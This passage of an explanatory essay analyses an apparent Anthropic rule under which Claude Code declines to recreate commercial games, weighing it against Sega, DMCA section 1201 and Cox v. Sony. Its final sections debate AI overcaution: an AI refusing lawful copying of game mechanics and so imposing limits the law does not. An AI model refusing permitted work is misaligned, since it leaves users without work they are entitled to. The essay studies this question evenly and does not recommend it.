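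This law helps people who decompile a game to find out how it works, or to make something new that works with it. It helps much less with a port, because a port gives players the original game on another machine, whereas Accolade's finished games were its own. Copyright covers a program both as source code and as the machine code a computer runs, so a game's owner has a strong argument that publishing a matching decompilation amounts to publishing a copy.

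The established projects ask players for their own copy of the game, which keeps the art and sound out of the download. But the download still contains the reconstructed code, so VGC goes further than *Sega* supports in calling such projects technically legal, although many copyright owners have not acted against them. The October browser ports that required no copy of the game were in a much weaker legal position.

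Congress added another obstacle in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 forbids getting around encryption or any other technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Breaking the protection can be unlawful even if the person owns the disc and what they do next would be fair use. Under one exception, a person who has the right to use a program may get past its protection to learn what they need to make an independently created program work with it. That resembles what Accolade did, but the exception does not clearly cover rebuilding the protected program itself.

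The measure has to actually control access. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated programs should leave alone. The court dismissed the claim because such a file does not count as a protection measure, and OpenAI had not circumvented one. The encryption on a PlayStation 4 game does control access, because the game is unreadable until someone decrypts it. The code on a Nintendo 64 cartridge is not encrypted, so projects based on that console are in a safer position than a port of *Bloodborne*.

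If Claude followed the wording of the game rule closely, it might explain how an old game's physics works but decline to assemble the results into a port. That would be fairly close to the line drawn in *Sega*, though there is no sign that Anthropic had the case in mind. The rule would be a poor guide to section 1201, however, because a user could ask for help removing a game's encryption without mentioning a recreation. Only Claude's other safeguards could then prevent it from helping.

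### When a toolmaker is liable for its users

Someone who uses Claude Code to make and publish an infringing game is responsible for it, and a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work. The copyright owner might prefer to sue Anthropic, which has more money, but the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) made such a suit considerably harder to win.

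Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

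The opinion, which seven justices joined, limits this kind of liability to companies that intend people to use their service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement through specific acts, as when two file-sharing companies marketed their software as a way to get copyrighted works, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. It is not enough to show that the company knew some customers would infringe or failed to stop them.

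Claude Code has obvious lawful uses, including most of the software people write with it, so Anthropic would be liable for its users' infringement only if it did something like advertise the tool as a way to get free copies of *Halo*. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about AI tools in general, as long as the provider does not market, design or steer them toward infringement. Many plaintiffs seem to agree. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), reported in July that another group of publishers had dropped their contributory infringement claims against AI companies, and expected most of the remaining claims to fail.

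Anthropic therefore didn't need a game rule to avoid this kind of liability. The rule may still help as evidence, because the Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favor. In the earlier file-sharing case, the evidence against the companies included their advertising and their failure to filter out infringing material.

*Cox* still leaves Anthropic some risk. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the Court did not rule on vicarious liability. A company can be vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and profits directly from it. The game rule could slightly help a copyright owner's case, since it shows that Anthropic can restrict what Claude Code builds. The owner would still have to show that Anthropic profits from the infringement itself, and a flat subscription fee may not be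 enough. A lower court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox for lack of a direct financial benefit.

Ochoa also criticizes the Court for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder usually has no contact with the customer after the sale, whereas a service provider can learn that a particular customer is infringing and decide whether to keep serving them. Claude Code is even more involved in what its customers do than Cox's service is, because the model reads the request and writes the game.

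Because of that involvement, a court might treat Anthropic as the one making the copy. *Cox* would then be no help, since it concerns liability for somebody else's infringement. Perplexity, an AI search company, faced a version of this argument in 2026 and responded that it cannot be liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Film studios are also suing the image generator Midjourney. They argue that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's reply that there is no evidence it encouraged anyone. A ruling on either dispute would probably be a better guide for Anthropic than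 *Cox*, which was about internet connections.

Anthropic has been a defendant in such cases. In 2025 a judge dismissed music publishers' claims that it was responsible for users who obtained song lyrics from Claude, but let the publishers file amended claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users "might" do so, and that the publishers or their investigators had apparently written some of the prompts. In late October 2026, around the time the first game rule appeared, a federal judge at a hearing in the continuing lyrics dispute called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Nothing connects that hearing with the game rule, but it suggests why Anthropic might want to be careful about what Claude copies.

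### Whether a company should refuse more than the law does

The best argument for a broad rule is that nobody can apply copyright law reliably during a coding session. Wolfson quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that decisions about where an idea ends and its expression begins must "inevitably be ad hoc". Xio had lawyers and still got it wrong, and Claude has much less to go on. A rule that refuses some copying the law allows leaves room for error, and it keeps users who have never heard of trade dress from building something they would have to withdraw.

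The law is also slow and expensive. Three years passed between the release of *Mino* and the ruling against it. If a stranger copies a small developer's game in a week, the developer cannot wait three years for a ruling or pay for the lawsuit, and may have no case anyway if the stranger took only the mechanics. A company rule can prevent some of that harm. This argument is weaker for the rule Anthropic wrote, since Claude is unlikely to recognize an unreleased game.

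On the other side, copyright leaves mechanics free so that others can build on them. The Supreme Court wrote in *Baker v. Selden* that the point of publishing a useful book is to let people use the knowledge in it, and game designers have always learned from each other's rules in the same way. *Dr. Mario*, for example, made something new from the rules of *Tetris*. If the most capable coding tools refuse to copy mechanics too closely, their makers are in effect giving the owners of famous games a right that Congress withheld. A developer whom Claude Code has refused can't plead fair use or produce a license, as a defendant in court could, and can only rephrase the request or complain to an Anthropic employee.

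The revised rule partly answers this objection by letting users name the game they are learning from. The objection is still a good one for licensed games, openly licensed code and copies with thoroughly new art. The case for refusing is strongest for a near-identical copy of a commercial game made without the owner's permission, such as *Mino*, which copyright law also prohibits. In other cases, Anthropic could bring the rule closer to the law by adding a few words about permission to the instruction, although Claude would have to take the user's word that they had it.
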